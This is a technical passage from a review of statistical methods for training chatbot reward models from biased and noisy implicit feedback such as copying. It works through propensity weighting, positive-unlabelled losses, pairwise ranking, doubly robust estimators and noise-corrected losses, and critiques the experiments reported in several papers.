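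L_SCAR = π A[−log p̂] + B[−log(1 − p̂)] − π A[−log(1 − p̂)],

where A is the average over copied responses and B is the average over all responses, copied or not. The first term is the loss on liked responses, and the other two together estimate the loss on disliked ones. Each average is unbiased for a fixed model, so their sum is too.

In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014) presented an earlier version. They showed that a developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate positive from unlabelled examples, with different weights on the two kinds of error. But they warned that convex losses, such as the one used in support vector machines, can put the decision boundary in the wrong place. The version with three terms works with any of the common losses, including cross-entropy.

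L_SCAR is the same as L_PW with one constant in place of e(x). Suppose the log holds equal numbers of factual answers and conversational replies. Users like 75% of them and copy 28.5%, so the constant is 0.285 / 0.75 = 0.38. Dividing the copying rates by it gives

- factual answers: 0.48 / 0.38 = 1.26
- conversational replies: 0.09 / 0.38 = 0.24

The two estimates average 0.75, the correct overall approval, but the first can't be a probability and the two are in the wrong order. Dividing every copying rate by the same constant can't change their order, so a SCAR estimator keeps any distortion that selection bias causes in the naive ranking.

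Flexible models are a problem here too. The last two terms of L_SCAR estimate a loss on disliked responses. The true loss can't be negative, but a network can make the estimate negative by memorizing the copied examples. Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The training loss fell below zero, and on new images the network started out better than one trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives but ended up worse.

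They fix this by replacing the sum of those two terms with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, when the sum falls too far below zero on a batch of data, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. This non-negative version had the lowest final loss on new digits. It is slightly biased, because replacing negative values with zero can only raise the average, but for a fixed model the bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows. Both versions remain in use, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on them for cases where one class is much rarer than the other.

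The non-negative correction prevents overfitting, but it doesn't repair a false SCAR assumption. In the running example, the sum can be negative even with unlimited data, because factual answers have an estimate above 1. If the model scores them 0.9999, the sum is well below zero, and replacing it with zero removes the penalty for high scores on conversational replies. Raising those scores from 0.24 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.01. With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero, its lowest possible value, as all scores approach 1.

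### Normalized weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, combine L_SCAR with propensities that vary between examples. They replace the plain average over copied responses with a weighted one, in which copied response i has the weight

ωᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/eⱼ).

The sum runs over all copied responses, so the weights add up to 1. If every estimated propensity is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out. Suppose a developer estimates propensities of 0.4 for factual answers and 0.05 for conversational replies, half the true values. L_PW would imply approval rates of 120% and 180%, while the normalized weights, with π = 0.75, give the correct 60% and 90%.

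With normalized weights, an error in only one propensity doesn't cancel, and it also distorts the estimates for other types of response. If the propensity estimate is right for factual answers but is 0.2 instead of 0.1 for conversational replies, the normalized weights give 0.86 for factual answers and 0.64 for conversational replies. L_PW would give 0.60 and 0.45, and the first would still be correct. An error in π does less harm because it multiplies all the estimates by the same factor, which preserves their order as long as none reaches 1.

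Normalizing also makes the estimate slightly biased, even with the true propensities. *PUe* shows that the deviation depends on how much the sum of the 1/e values differs from the actual number of liked responses. The two are relatively close in a large log.

The bigger difficulty is that *PUe* estimates the propensities e(x) with a network trained to distinguish labelled from unlabelled examples. Such a network learns the copying rate p(x)e(x) instead, even with the penalty *PUe* adds to keep the sum of the estimates close to the number of labels. In the running example, it would estimate 0.48 and 0.09. Both kinds of response would then get the same total weight, since 480 / 0.48 = 90 / 0.09 = 1,000, and the reward model would score both 0.75.

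This propensity estimate is correct only where every user likes the response, because p(x) is then 1. Image datasets nearly meet this condition, since a picture of an even digit is even for everyone. With biased labels, combining the method with the non-negative estimator raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on small photographs. On a dataset of Alzheimer's patients, accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%, well within the variation between runs. Users disagree about most chatbot responses, so the method is likely to blur the differences a reward model should learn.

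### Comparing copied with uncopied responses

A reward model only has to rank responses, so one could skip the probabilities and train on pairs. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, introduced the standard method for recommender systems, Bayesian Personalized Ranking. It pairs an item i that the user clicked with an item j that the user didn't, and minimizes

−log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

This is the loss usually used to train reward models on annotators' comparisons, with the clicked item treated as preferred to the unclicked one. For a chatbot, each pair would consist of a copied response and an uncopied response to the same prompt, so the log must contain multiple responses per prompt.

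BPR doesn't correct for selection bias. If feedback on the two responses is independent, i gets a copy and j doesn't with probability cᵢ(1 − cⱼ), where c is the copying rate. The best score for each response is therefore the log-odds of its copying rate. In the running example, BPR would predict that a factual answer beats a conversational reply 90% of the time. If it were trained on which responses users liked, it would predict that the conversational reply wins 86% of the time.

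Saito (2020), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback*, extended the propensity correction to pairs. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, give the loss for each pair as

(Yᵢ/eᵢ)(1 − Yⱼ/eⱼ) × [−log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)].

The proof applies the earlier one twice. The expected value of Y/e is p for each response, so if feedback on the two responses is independent, the expected weight is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), the probability that the user likes i and dislikes j.

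The weights can be extreme. For two conversational replies, the weight is 10 if the user copies only the first and 10 × (−9) = −90 if they copy both. On average, the positive weights contribute 0.82 and the negative ones −0.73, which leaves the correct 0.09. A small log may contain too few cases where the user copied both replies for its average to be close to 0.09.

Ren and colleagues point out that in practice people clip the negative values, which makes the method biased again. When they tuned the clipping threshold, the best threshold was always very close to zero, which discards almost all the negative weights. In the running example, discarding them all would make factual answers win 54% of comparisons with conversational replies, so the order would still be wrong.

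Ren and colleagues propose a different weight, which applies only when the user clicks i and not j:

(1/eᵢ) × (1 − pⱼ)/(1 − pⱼeⱼ).

The second factor is the posterior probability that a silent user disliked j, which also appears in SAR-EM and ImplicitRM. The weight is never negative, and it contains only one inverse propensity. But Ren and colleagues take pⱼ from a separate model trained with the loss of Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, so any error in that model carries over into the weight.

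They compared the methods on two datasets with randomized test ratings, Yahoo! R3 for songs and Coat for clothing. The figures measure the ranking quality of the top five recommendations, averaged over 50 runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| BPR, no correction | 0.104 | 0.121 |
| Unbiased BPR without clipping | 0.104 | 0.126 |
| Unbiased BPR with clipping | 0.107 | 0.127 |
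| Ren and colleagues' version | 0.110 | 0.129 |

On the song data, the unclipped loss did no better than a method that ignored the bias. All the corrected methods used propensities based on popularity, so the proof of unbiasedness may not have applied to any of them.

### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a propensity with a separate guess at the answer, and needs only one of them to be right. Let O be 1 if the data reveal a user's preference and 0 if they don't, and let m(x) be the guess at p(x). The estimate of Y* is

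m(x) + (O/ê)(Y* − m(x)).

It starts from the guess and corrects it using the users whose preferences are known. If O = 1 with probability e, whether or not the user likes the response, the estimate averages m + (e/ê)(p − m). Its error is therefore

(1 − e/ê)(m − p).

This bias is zero if either ê or m is correct, and if both are moderately wrong, their errors multiply into a small one. With ê = 0.2 instead of 0.1 and m = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimate averages 0.85, while weighting alone gives 0.45. The true value is 0.9.

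O can come from a survey but not from copies, because the log doesn't show which silent users were disposed to act. If a developer asks a random 5% of users whether they liked a response and they all answer, e is exactly 0.05, though it would be uncertain again if some people ignored the question. m can come from a reward model trained on copies, however biased that model is. For a conversational reply, weighting the survey answers alone gives a variance of 17.2 per user. With m = 0.9 the variance falls to 1.8, so the survey could be about a tenth of the size for the same precision. With the naive score of 0.09 as the guess, the variance is 14.3, but the estimate is still unbiased.

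*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies the idea to language models. Its method, causal preference optimization, learns from texts, each paired with one reader's numerical response, such as a rating. It aims to maximize V(f), the average response randomly chosen people would give to texts written by language model f.

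The bias they worry about comes from readers choosing what to read. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely both to engage with it and to rate it highly. The method therefore uses data from crowdsourcing, where readers get their texts at random. If P_R(x) is the probability that the experiment assigns text x and P_f(x) is the probability that the model writes it, then

V(f) = average over the data of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] × Y.

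The doubly robust version adds a model g(x) that predicts readers' responses:

V(f) = average over the data of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] × (Y − g(x)) + average of g(x) over texts from f.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency prove that the estimate is unbiased if either P_R or g is correct. The experimenters know P_R because they assigned the texts, so the estimate stays unbiased even if g is learned from a larger dataset in which people chose their own reading. The second version has less variance if g predicts better than a constant and the language model generates many more texts than the experiment contains.

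The proof also requires overlap, meaning that the model never writes a text the experiment could not have assigned. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency expect this to hold well enough in practice. Strictly, though, an experiment with a fixed collection of texts gives every other text a probability of zero, while a language model can write almost anything. One can instead treat the collection as a sample from a broader distribution, but P_R is then an estimate, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy. Probability ratios for long texts can also be very large. If f makes each of 100 words 5% more likely, the text's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, about 131.

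More importantly for implicit feedback, V(f) is the average of whatever Y records. If Y records whether a reader copied the response, a perfect version of this method would train the language model to write responses that people copy. In the running example, it would assign factual answers a value of 0.48 and conversational replies a value of 0.09, the same as the naive objective. Random assignment removes the effect of who reads which text, but the text still affects readers' willingness to copy it.

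### What each objective must know

The likelihood objective doesn't need measured propensities, but it needs a restriction, such as SAR-EM's limit on which features affect the propensities. Except for the doubly robust estimators, every objective in the table that aims to recover what users like also assumes that users never copy a response they dislike.

| Objective | What the developer must know | Main way it fails |
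|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Ratios between the propensities of clicked items | Needs items that compete for positions; can't score single responses |
| Propensity-weighted PU loss | The propensity of every copied response | Scores run to 1 if the propensity is too low |
| SCAR estimators | The overall share of liked responses, and that all liked responses have the same propensity | Keeps the naive ranking if propensities differ |
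| PUe | The overall share of liked responses, and ratios between propensities | An error in one propensity distorts the scores of other responses |
| BPR | That propensities are equal | Ranks by copying rate |
| Unbiased BPR | The propensities of both responses, and that feedback on them is independent | Very large positive and negative weights |
| Doubly robust estimators | Whose preferences the data reveal, and either the propensity or a correct model of preferences | Can't tell observed dislike from silence in a log of copies |
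| Likelihood objective (ImplicitRM) | A restriction that separates liking from propensity | Without one, the starting values and the design of the networks decide the scores |

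## Correcting feedback that is wrong

Even a developer who knows every propensity e(x) will overrate bad responses if some copies are mistakes. Besides slips of the finger, a user might copy a poor answer to show a colleague how poor it is, and ImplicitRM would still give that copy a weight of 1. Let ν(x) be the probability that a user who dislikes x copies it anyway. The copying rate becomes

c(x) = p(x)e(x) + (1 − p(x))ν(x).

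Suppose ν is 5% for every response, and add some dull conversational replies, which only 10% of users like, to the running example.

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies | Dull conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked (p) | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Propensity (e) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Copying rate (c) | 50% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Share of copies that are mistakes | 4% | 5% | 82% |
| Score if every copy counts as sincere (c/e) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

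The last row gives the scores that the likelihood objective and the propensity-weighted loss would reach with the correct propensities, which are too high by (1 − p)ν/e. Mistakes hardly matter for responses that most people like. But when users copy a dull reply, it is nearly always by mistake, and dividing by a propensity of 0.1 multiplies the contribution of those mistakes to the score by ten.

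### Two equations for the corrected loss

*CleanRM* corrects for wrong feedback by changing what each copy and each silence adds to the loss. Pan and colleagues write μ(x) = 1 − e(x) for the probability that a user who likes x leaves no positive feedback. Let ℓ₁ = −log p̂ be the usual loss on a liked response and ℓ₀ = −log(1 − p̂) the loss on a disliked one. They look for a loss C for copies and a loss S for silence such that the expected loss is ℓ₁ if the user liked the response and ℓ₀ if the user disliked it.

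A user who likes the response copies it with probability 1 − μ, and the average should then be ℓ₁. A user who dislikes it copies it with probability ν, and the average should be ℓ₀. This gives two equations:

(1 − μ)C + μS = ℓ₁

νC + (1 − ν)S = ℓ₀.

To find C, multiply the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtract. The factor in front of C is (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, which simplifies to 1 − μ − ν. Solving for S in the same way gives

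C = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

S = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose users fail to copy 40% of the responses they like and copy 10% of those they dislike. The denominator is 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, so a copy counts as 1.8 likes and −0.8 dislikes, while the absence of a copy counts as −0.2 likes and 1.2 dislikes. If users like 600 of 1,000 responses, they copy 360 of those and 40 of the other 400.

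| | Responses | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 400 | 400 × 1.8 = 720 | 400 × −0.8 = −320 |
| Not copied | 600 | 600 × −0.2 = −120 | 600 × 1.2 = 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The totals match the true preferences, while the naive objective would count 400 likes and 600 dislikes.

Both weights on likes come from the formula (Y − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), and the weight on dislikes is 1 minus that. The corrected loss is therefore the ideal objective with the formula in place of Y*. If nobody copies by mistake, ν = 0 and the formula becomes Y/e, which gives the propensity-weighted loss, so missing feedback is a special case of noise.

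Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the two rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1. As with the propensity-weighted loss, this holds for any p̂. The condition on μ + ν means that people who like a response copy it more often than people who dislike it. If both groups copied equally often, copying would be unrelated to liking the response, and the formula would divide by zero.

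Conversational replies come close to that limit. With e = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, the denominator is 0.05, so a copy counts as 19 likes and −18 dislikes. The variance for one reply is 34, compared with 8.2 for the propensity-weighted loss when nobody makes mistakes.

Memorization is also more dangerous than with the propensity-weighted loss. When ν is above zero, the loss term for a like has a negative weight on uncopied responses, so a network can lower the loss without limit by scoring these responses ever closer to 0, as well as by scoring copied ones ever closer to 1.

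Small errors in ν matter most for bad responses. If a developer sets ν to 3% instead of 5%, the estimated liking for dull replies rises from 10% to 36%, while the estimate for the better conversational replies rises only from 90% to 93%. If the developer sets ν to 6%, the estimate for dull replies becomes negative, and training drives their score to 0.

An older method called forward correction avoids negative weights. It leaves the loss unchanged and uses the reward model's score, p̂, to predict the copying rate as ν + (1 − μ − ν)p̂, then compares that prediction with the log. The loss can't fall below zero, and a flexible model with the correct rates still reaches p̂ = p. Pan and colleagues object that forward correction is right only in the limit of unlimited data, and their own loss did better in their simulations. But their proof of unbiasedness doesn't settle which method is better,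 because it doesn't rule out memorization.

### Noise and selection together in CausalRM

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues correct separately for errors in feedback and for users being more likely to give feedback on some responses than others. For the errors, they model how mistakes arise and build a surrogate loss that they prove equivalent to the original loss under noise-free conditions. For the uneven feedback, they reweight the training examples using the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. After using the method in RLHF, they report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks.

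People prefer to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. Weighting votes by a propensity that depends only on the response can correct for some responses attracting fewer votes than others, but not for unhappy users voting more often than happy ones. Suppose 10% of users who like a response vote on it, and 30% of those who dislike it do. If 90% of users like the response, then 9% vote it up and 3% vote it down. Dividing every vote by the response's overall feedback rate of 12% gives an estimate that 75% of users like it, instead of 90%.

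### Votes for the wrong response

When users choose between two responses, the equivalent of a mistaken copy is a vote for the response they like less. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that a share η of votes, below one half, goes to the wrong response. If Δ is the reward gap r_A − r_B, the probability of a recorded vote for A is

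η + (1 − 2η)σ(Δ).

With η = 0.2, this becomes 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ), the same as the earlier model in which 60% of voters read both responses and the rest pick at random. A gap of Δ = 2 again gives A 73% of the votes.

Their unbiased reward model (URM) loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, without a constant that doesn't affect training:

L_URM = −log[ (exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ], where a = η/(1 − η).

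Here Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the other one. A model trained on the 73% vote share with the correct η learns the true gap of 2 instead of about half of it. Wang and colleagues also give a formula that converts a noisy gap into a true one after training, but reinforcement learning scores new responses one at a time, so they build the correction into the loss instead.

Here, "unbiased" means that the URM loss leads to the same rewards as the ordinary loss on error-free votes, even though the two losses differ on average. For example, if everyone prefers response A, 20% of votes are wrong, and the model gives A a lead of 2, the average URM loss is 0.51 with the constant restored, whereas the ordinary loss on error-free votes would be 0.13. The URM loss is therefore a version of forward correction. For comparisons, setting μ = ν = η in the formulas for C and S gives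 a loss that does match on average, which an earlier method, rDPO, uses.

The same correction works in direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on comparisons directly. DPO treats the following quantity as the reward of a response y to a prompt x:

β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and β is a constant. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely. The unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO) loss is L_URM with Δ set to the difference between two such rewards.

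Both losses reduce the influence of votes that strongly contradict the model. Under the standard loss, such a vote produces a gradient on the reward gap with magnitude close to 1, the maximum. Under URM with η = 0.2, the magnitude never exceeds one third. It peaks when the chosen response's reward is 0.69 below the rejected one's and falls toward zero as the deficit grows. Like the attention weights described earlier, this down-weighting works well only if the model is already roughly right.

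#### When it is safe to overestimate the noise

The developer has to choose η, the assumed error rate, and Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm. They illustrate this with simulated votes for a single pair of responses, with 20% or 40% of the votes wrong. Training with the standard loss gave preference probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.6, while URM with η set to 0.4 recovered the true preference in both cases. They add that if the error rate varies from pair to pair, a single η is enough as long as it is at least as high as the highest rate.

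But the proof assumes that everyone really prefers the same response, so any minority vote must be an error. The correct reward gap is then infinite, so overcorrecting can't overshoot it. Suppose instead that there are no errors and 70% of users prefer A. The correct gap is 0.85. Setting η to 0.2 raises it to 1.61, and setting η to 0.3 makes it infinite, as if users were unanimous. The reward model would still score A higher, and Wang and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the right choice within each pair. But the size of the gap also matters for reinforcement learning, because it determines how much the language model will sacrifice on other goals to satisfy this preference.

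URM also uses one error rate for both directions, although errors might favor one side. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* argues that one can effectively treat such asymmetric noise as symmetric. For example, suppose 30% of voters who prefer the right-hand response pick the left one by mistake, and 10% of those who prefer the left-hand response pick the right one. If the site randomizes the positions, each response appears on each side half the time, so the average error rate is 20% whichever response is better. Randomizing positions wouldn't help if voters mistakenly favored longer responses, because a response has the same length on either side.

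### Why the noise rates need clean labels

Pan and colleagues note in *CleanRM* that noise rates which vary from one example to another generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. For each response, the log supplies one number, the copying rate, which depends on three unknowns:

c = ν + (1 − μ − ν)p.

If users sometimes copy responses by mistake, a copying rate of 40% could go with any approval rate from 0 to 100%. Users might like 60% of the responses, fail to copy 40% of those and copy 10% of the rest. They might also like exactly the 40% they copy, or like none and make every copy by mistake. If users copied only responses they liked, the copying rate would be a lower limit on approval.

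If the error rates were the same for all responses, a few extreme examples would be enough to estimate them. When everyone dislikes a response, the fraction of users who copy it is ν, and when everyone likes it, the fraction is 1 − μ. But if the rates vary between responses, each example gives only its own error rate.

CleanRM therefore uses a small set of clean labels, meaning responses for which the developer knows the true preference. In the experiments, these made up 5% of the training data. A separate network estimates the two noise rates for each text, and training repeats four steps:

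1. Estimate μ and ν for every entry in the noisy log.
2. Convert each entry into an estimated preference, (Y − ν̂)/(1 − μ̂ − ν̂).
3. Find the cheapest way to match these entries with the clean labels.
4. Adjust the noise network to make the match cheaper.

When this is finished, the estimated rates go into C and S, and the reward model trains on the corrected loss.

The third step uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by how much work it takes to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. CleanRM penalizes matching a log entry with a clean label by the difference between their preferences plus the squared distance between their embeddings. Without the embedding distance, the algorithm could match a liked conversation with a liked factual answer and get the overall approval rate right but the rate for each kind of response wrong.

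Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true rates if, for each text, the distribution of recovered preferences approaches the distribution of true preferences. They also assume that the algorithm matches texts only with closer and closer neighbors, and that each neighborhood contains both liked and disliked responses.

This theorem does not fully justify the algorithm. At the true rates of 40% and 10%, individual entries have estimated preferences of 1.8 and −0.2, while clean labels are always 1 or 0, so the distributions differ even though their averages agree. If mismatch is measured by the squared difference in preference, matching the 1,000 responses in the table above gives an average mismatch of 0.56 at the true rates, but only 0.20 if the network estimates both rates as zero. Zero noise always minimizes this mismatch, since raising μ̂ pushes the value for a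 copy above 1 and raising ν̂ pushes the value for silence below 0.

CleanRM rescales the costs within each batch, which can move the minimum, so the algorithm need not end up at zero noise. It also beat every competing method on its main measure of accuracy in simulations. But the proof is about the average recovered preference among users who share the same true preference, and it doesn't show why matching individual values should find the right rates.

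#### Asking the users who left the feedback

A developer can get more from clean labels by collecting them for entries already in the log. Clean labels on other responses reveal p but not how the noise splits between μ and ν. In the example, p = 0.6 and c = 0.4 fit the true rates, but they also fit μ = 1/3 and ν = 0, so both pairs of rates give the right average approval. If the group contains two equally common responses, one copied 30% of the time and the other 50%, the true rates give scores of 0.4 and 0.8, while the other pair gives 0.45 and 0.75, which understates the difference.

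A survey could estimate μ and ν by asking 500 users whether they liked the response they had just received and checking whether they copied it. If 300 liked it, and 180 of them copied it while 120 did not, μ is about 40%. If 20 of the other 200 copied it, ν is about 10%. The standard errors would be about 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, and acknowledge that these may be costly in some fields. Implicit feedback is also difficult for experts to check, because they can judge whether an answer is correct but not whether a particular user liked it. Surveying users can give biased results if the people who answer are not typical.

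### Discarding suspect examples

A developer without clean labels could instead try to find the wrong labels and leave them out. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SelectiveRM in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. To show the scale of the problem, they ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
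|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The two highest figures are hard to believe as error rates. If 48% of the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, the dataset would contain almost no information. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, so if the labels were applied to single responses, a good answer that lost to a better one could look like an error. People may also have disagreed. Pan and colleagues cite the low figures to justify treating the labels in the first three datasets as correct in their experiments.

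SelectiveRM also uses optimal transport, but it matches the labels with the reward model's own predictions. The cost again combines the difference in preference with the distance between embeddings, so a label has a high cost if it contradicts the predictions for similar texts. Ordinary optimal transport must match all the data, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ and leaves out the part with the highest cost. The reward model then trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats. The best κ in the paper's experiments was roughly 1 minus the share of wrong labels, so the developer still needs to estimate that share.

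In place of unbiasedness, Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound. With full matching,

L_ideal ≤ matching cost + average of ρ(x) × largest possible loss,

where ρ(x) is the probability that the label on x is wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong and the loss can't exceed 1, the second term is 0.2, and no amount of training reduces it. With partial matching, the same bound applies to the examples that remain, and the second term shrinks if the discarded ones contain most of the errors.

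This guarantee is weaker in two ways. The bound for partial matching covers only the examples that SelectiveRM keeps, so a model could satisfy it and still do badly on the rest. The proof also requires a bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two values never exceeds the sum of the losses between each of them and a third value. Absolute error qualifies, but squared error and cross-entropy, the two losses the paper suggests for training, do not.

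The larger problem for implicit feedback is that the filter may treat correct labels as suspect. In the original running example, users like 900 of 1,000 conversational replies but copy only 90. Because copies are rare, a filter that discards the most inconsistent 10% could remove all 90 and leave a score of 0, even though all the errors are among the replies users didn't copy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and that it may fail if the errors follow a systematic pattern, as they do under selection bias.

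Discarding feedback can also distort the scores when the feedback contains no errors. If 60% of users like a response and 40% dislike it, the dislikes are harder to match. With κ = 0.8, SelectiveRM would drop half of them, and the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

### Mistaken copies in the four groups

The likelihood objective can also allow for mistakes, without negative weights or discarded data. The following extension of ImplicitRM is an illustration, not a published method. It keeps the four groups but lets users in both "disliked" groups copy a response with probability ν. (A user who likes a response and copies it by accident has still given the right signal, so e already includes such copies.) The probability of a copy is then

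p̂ê + ν(1 − p̂),

which is the copying rate that forward correction predicts. Bayes' rule gives the weight on liking after a copy:

w = p̂ê / [ p̂ê + ν(1 − p̂) ].

After silence, it is

w = p̂(1 − ê) / [ 1 − p̂ê − ν(1 − p̂) ].

If ν = 0, the first weight is 1 and the second is ImplicitRM's usual weight. With ν = 0.05 and the true probabilities, the weights are as follows.

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies | Dull conversational replies |
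|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after a copy, ImplicitRM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after a copy, with mistakes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Weight after silence, with mistakes | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Copying a dull reply now counts as less than a fifth of a like. Averaging the weights over cases where users copied the reply and cases where they did nothing gives the true approval rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1.

These weights stay between 0 and 1, so they avoid the extreme values of the corrected loss, where a copied conversational reply counts as 19 likes. But unlike the corrected weights, they depend on p̂. If p̂ for dull replies starts at 0.5, the weight after a copy is 0.67 instead of 0.18, and one complete round of EM lowers p̂ only to 0.496. As before, EM is slow where people rarely copy.

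Maximizing the likelihood can't identify ν either, because a higher ν with a lower p̂ fits the log just as well. A developer could estimate ν by counting how often users copy replies that nobody could like, such as garbled text. The estimate would be too high for ordinary replies if people copy garbled text to report it, and too low if they are more likely to copy a reply that looks right at first but turns out to be wrong than to copy garbled text.

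## Experiments with simulated feedback

Real logs don't record whether users who gave no feedback liked a response, so researchers can't use them to measure how well these corrections work. Instead, they simulate feedback by taking a dataset in which every response has an explicit rating, turning the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hiding or flipping some of them according to a rule they choose. They then train a reward model on the altered labels and test it on responses with their true labels.

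A simulation can rule a method out, because a method that fails on feedback that fits its assumptions is unlikely to do better on a real log. Success is harder to interpret, because it depends on the rule used to simulate the feedback. If the rule never produces mistaken feedback, for example, a good score is no evidence that the method can handle mistakes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit RM*, tested their method on three public datasets:

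- HelpSteer has about 37,000 prompt-response pairs, which people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4.
- UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues, with ratings of potential harm from 0 to 3.

They split each scale at its median to get likes and dislikes. None of these labels records what a user liked. The "true preference" in UltraFeedback is a language model's rating. In PKU-SafeRLHF it is a judgment about harm, and a user who copies dangerous instructions might disagree with that judgment.

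### ImplicitRM on three datasets

The main measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the labels. A model that gives every response the average score gets 0, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Dataset | Naive objective | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 (non-negative PU estimator) | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 (SelectMix) | 0.52 |
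| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 (LaGAM) | 0.79 |

SelectMix is a method for learning from noisy labels, and LaGAM is a method for learning from positive and unlabeled data. ImplicitRM beat the naive objective by a wide margin and beat the best of 14 other methods by 0.03 to 0.05.

Other methods had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on all three datasets, although the paper states that ImplicitRM did best on every measure. On HelpSteer, five methods had a lower error, and the best of them, a doubly robust estimator, scored 0.24 against ImplicitRM's 0.29. Absolute error favors overconfident scores, so this isn't a serious failing. If 60% of users like a response, the correct score of 0.6 has an average absolute error of 0.48, while a score of 1 has an average error of 0.40. Despite its low absolute error, the doubly robust estimator had an R² of just 0.09 on HelpSteer.

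One of ImplicitRM's figures for HelpSteer must be wrong. The paper reports a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.29 and an R² of 0.31. Given the variance implied by the other methods' results, an RMSE of 0.29 would mean an R² of about 0.61, while an R² of 0.31 would mean an RMSE of 0.39. The RMSE is probably the misprint, since an R² of 0.61 would be more than twice that of any other method.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment with other language models as the backbone, the frozen model that turns text into a vector.

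| Backbone | R², naive objective | R², ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Changing the objective helped more than changing the model. ImplicitRM with the smallest backbone beat the naive objective with the largest. However, the LLaMA2 figures can't all be right. The naive results for both LLaMA2 models imply that the labels have a variance of 0.27 or 0.28, but the variance of labels that are each 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.25.

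Another experiment varied α, the share of liked responses that keep their copies. All the methods improved as α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive objective shrank from about 0.65 to 0.1. When Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size on HelpSteer, ImplicitRM beat the strongest competitors in nine settings out of ten.

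### Ablations and missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues disabled parts of ImplicitRM one at a time to find out which ones matter. One variant sets the probability of the "liked, passive" group to zero and rescales the other groups' probabilities. Another freezes the propensity network.

| R² | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive objective | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
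| Without the "liked, passive" group | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| With the propensity network frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The second row is puzzling. When the "liked, passive" group is empty, ImplicitRM's preference loss is the same as the naive objective, so the first two rows should differ only by chance, but they differ by 0.13 to 0.30.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two versions may have had different learning rates or stopped training at different points, or the code may depart from the published formulas. The difference accounts for 56% to 80% of ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive objective, depending on the dataset, and is several times larger than ImplicitRM's lead over the best competing method. Repeated runs with different random starting values would show how much of that lead is due to chance, but the paper gives a single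 figure for each method.

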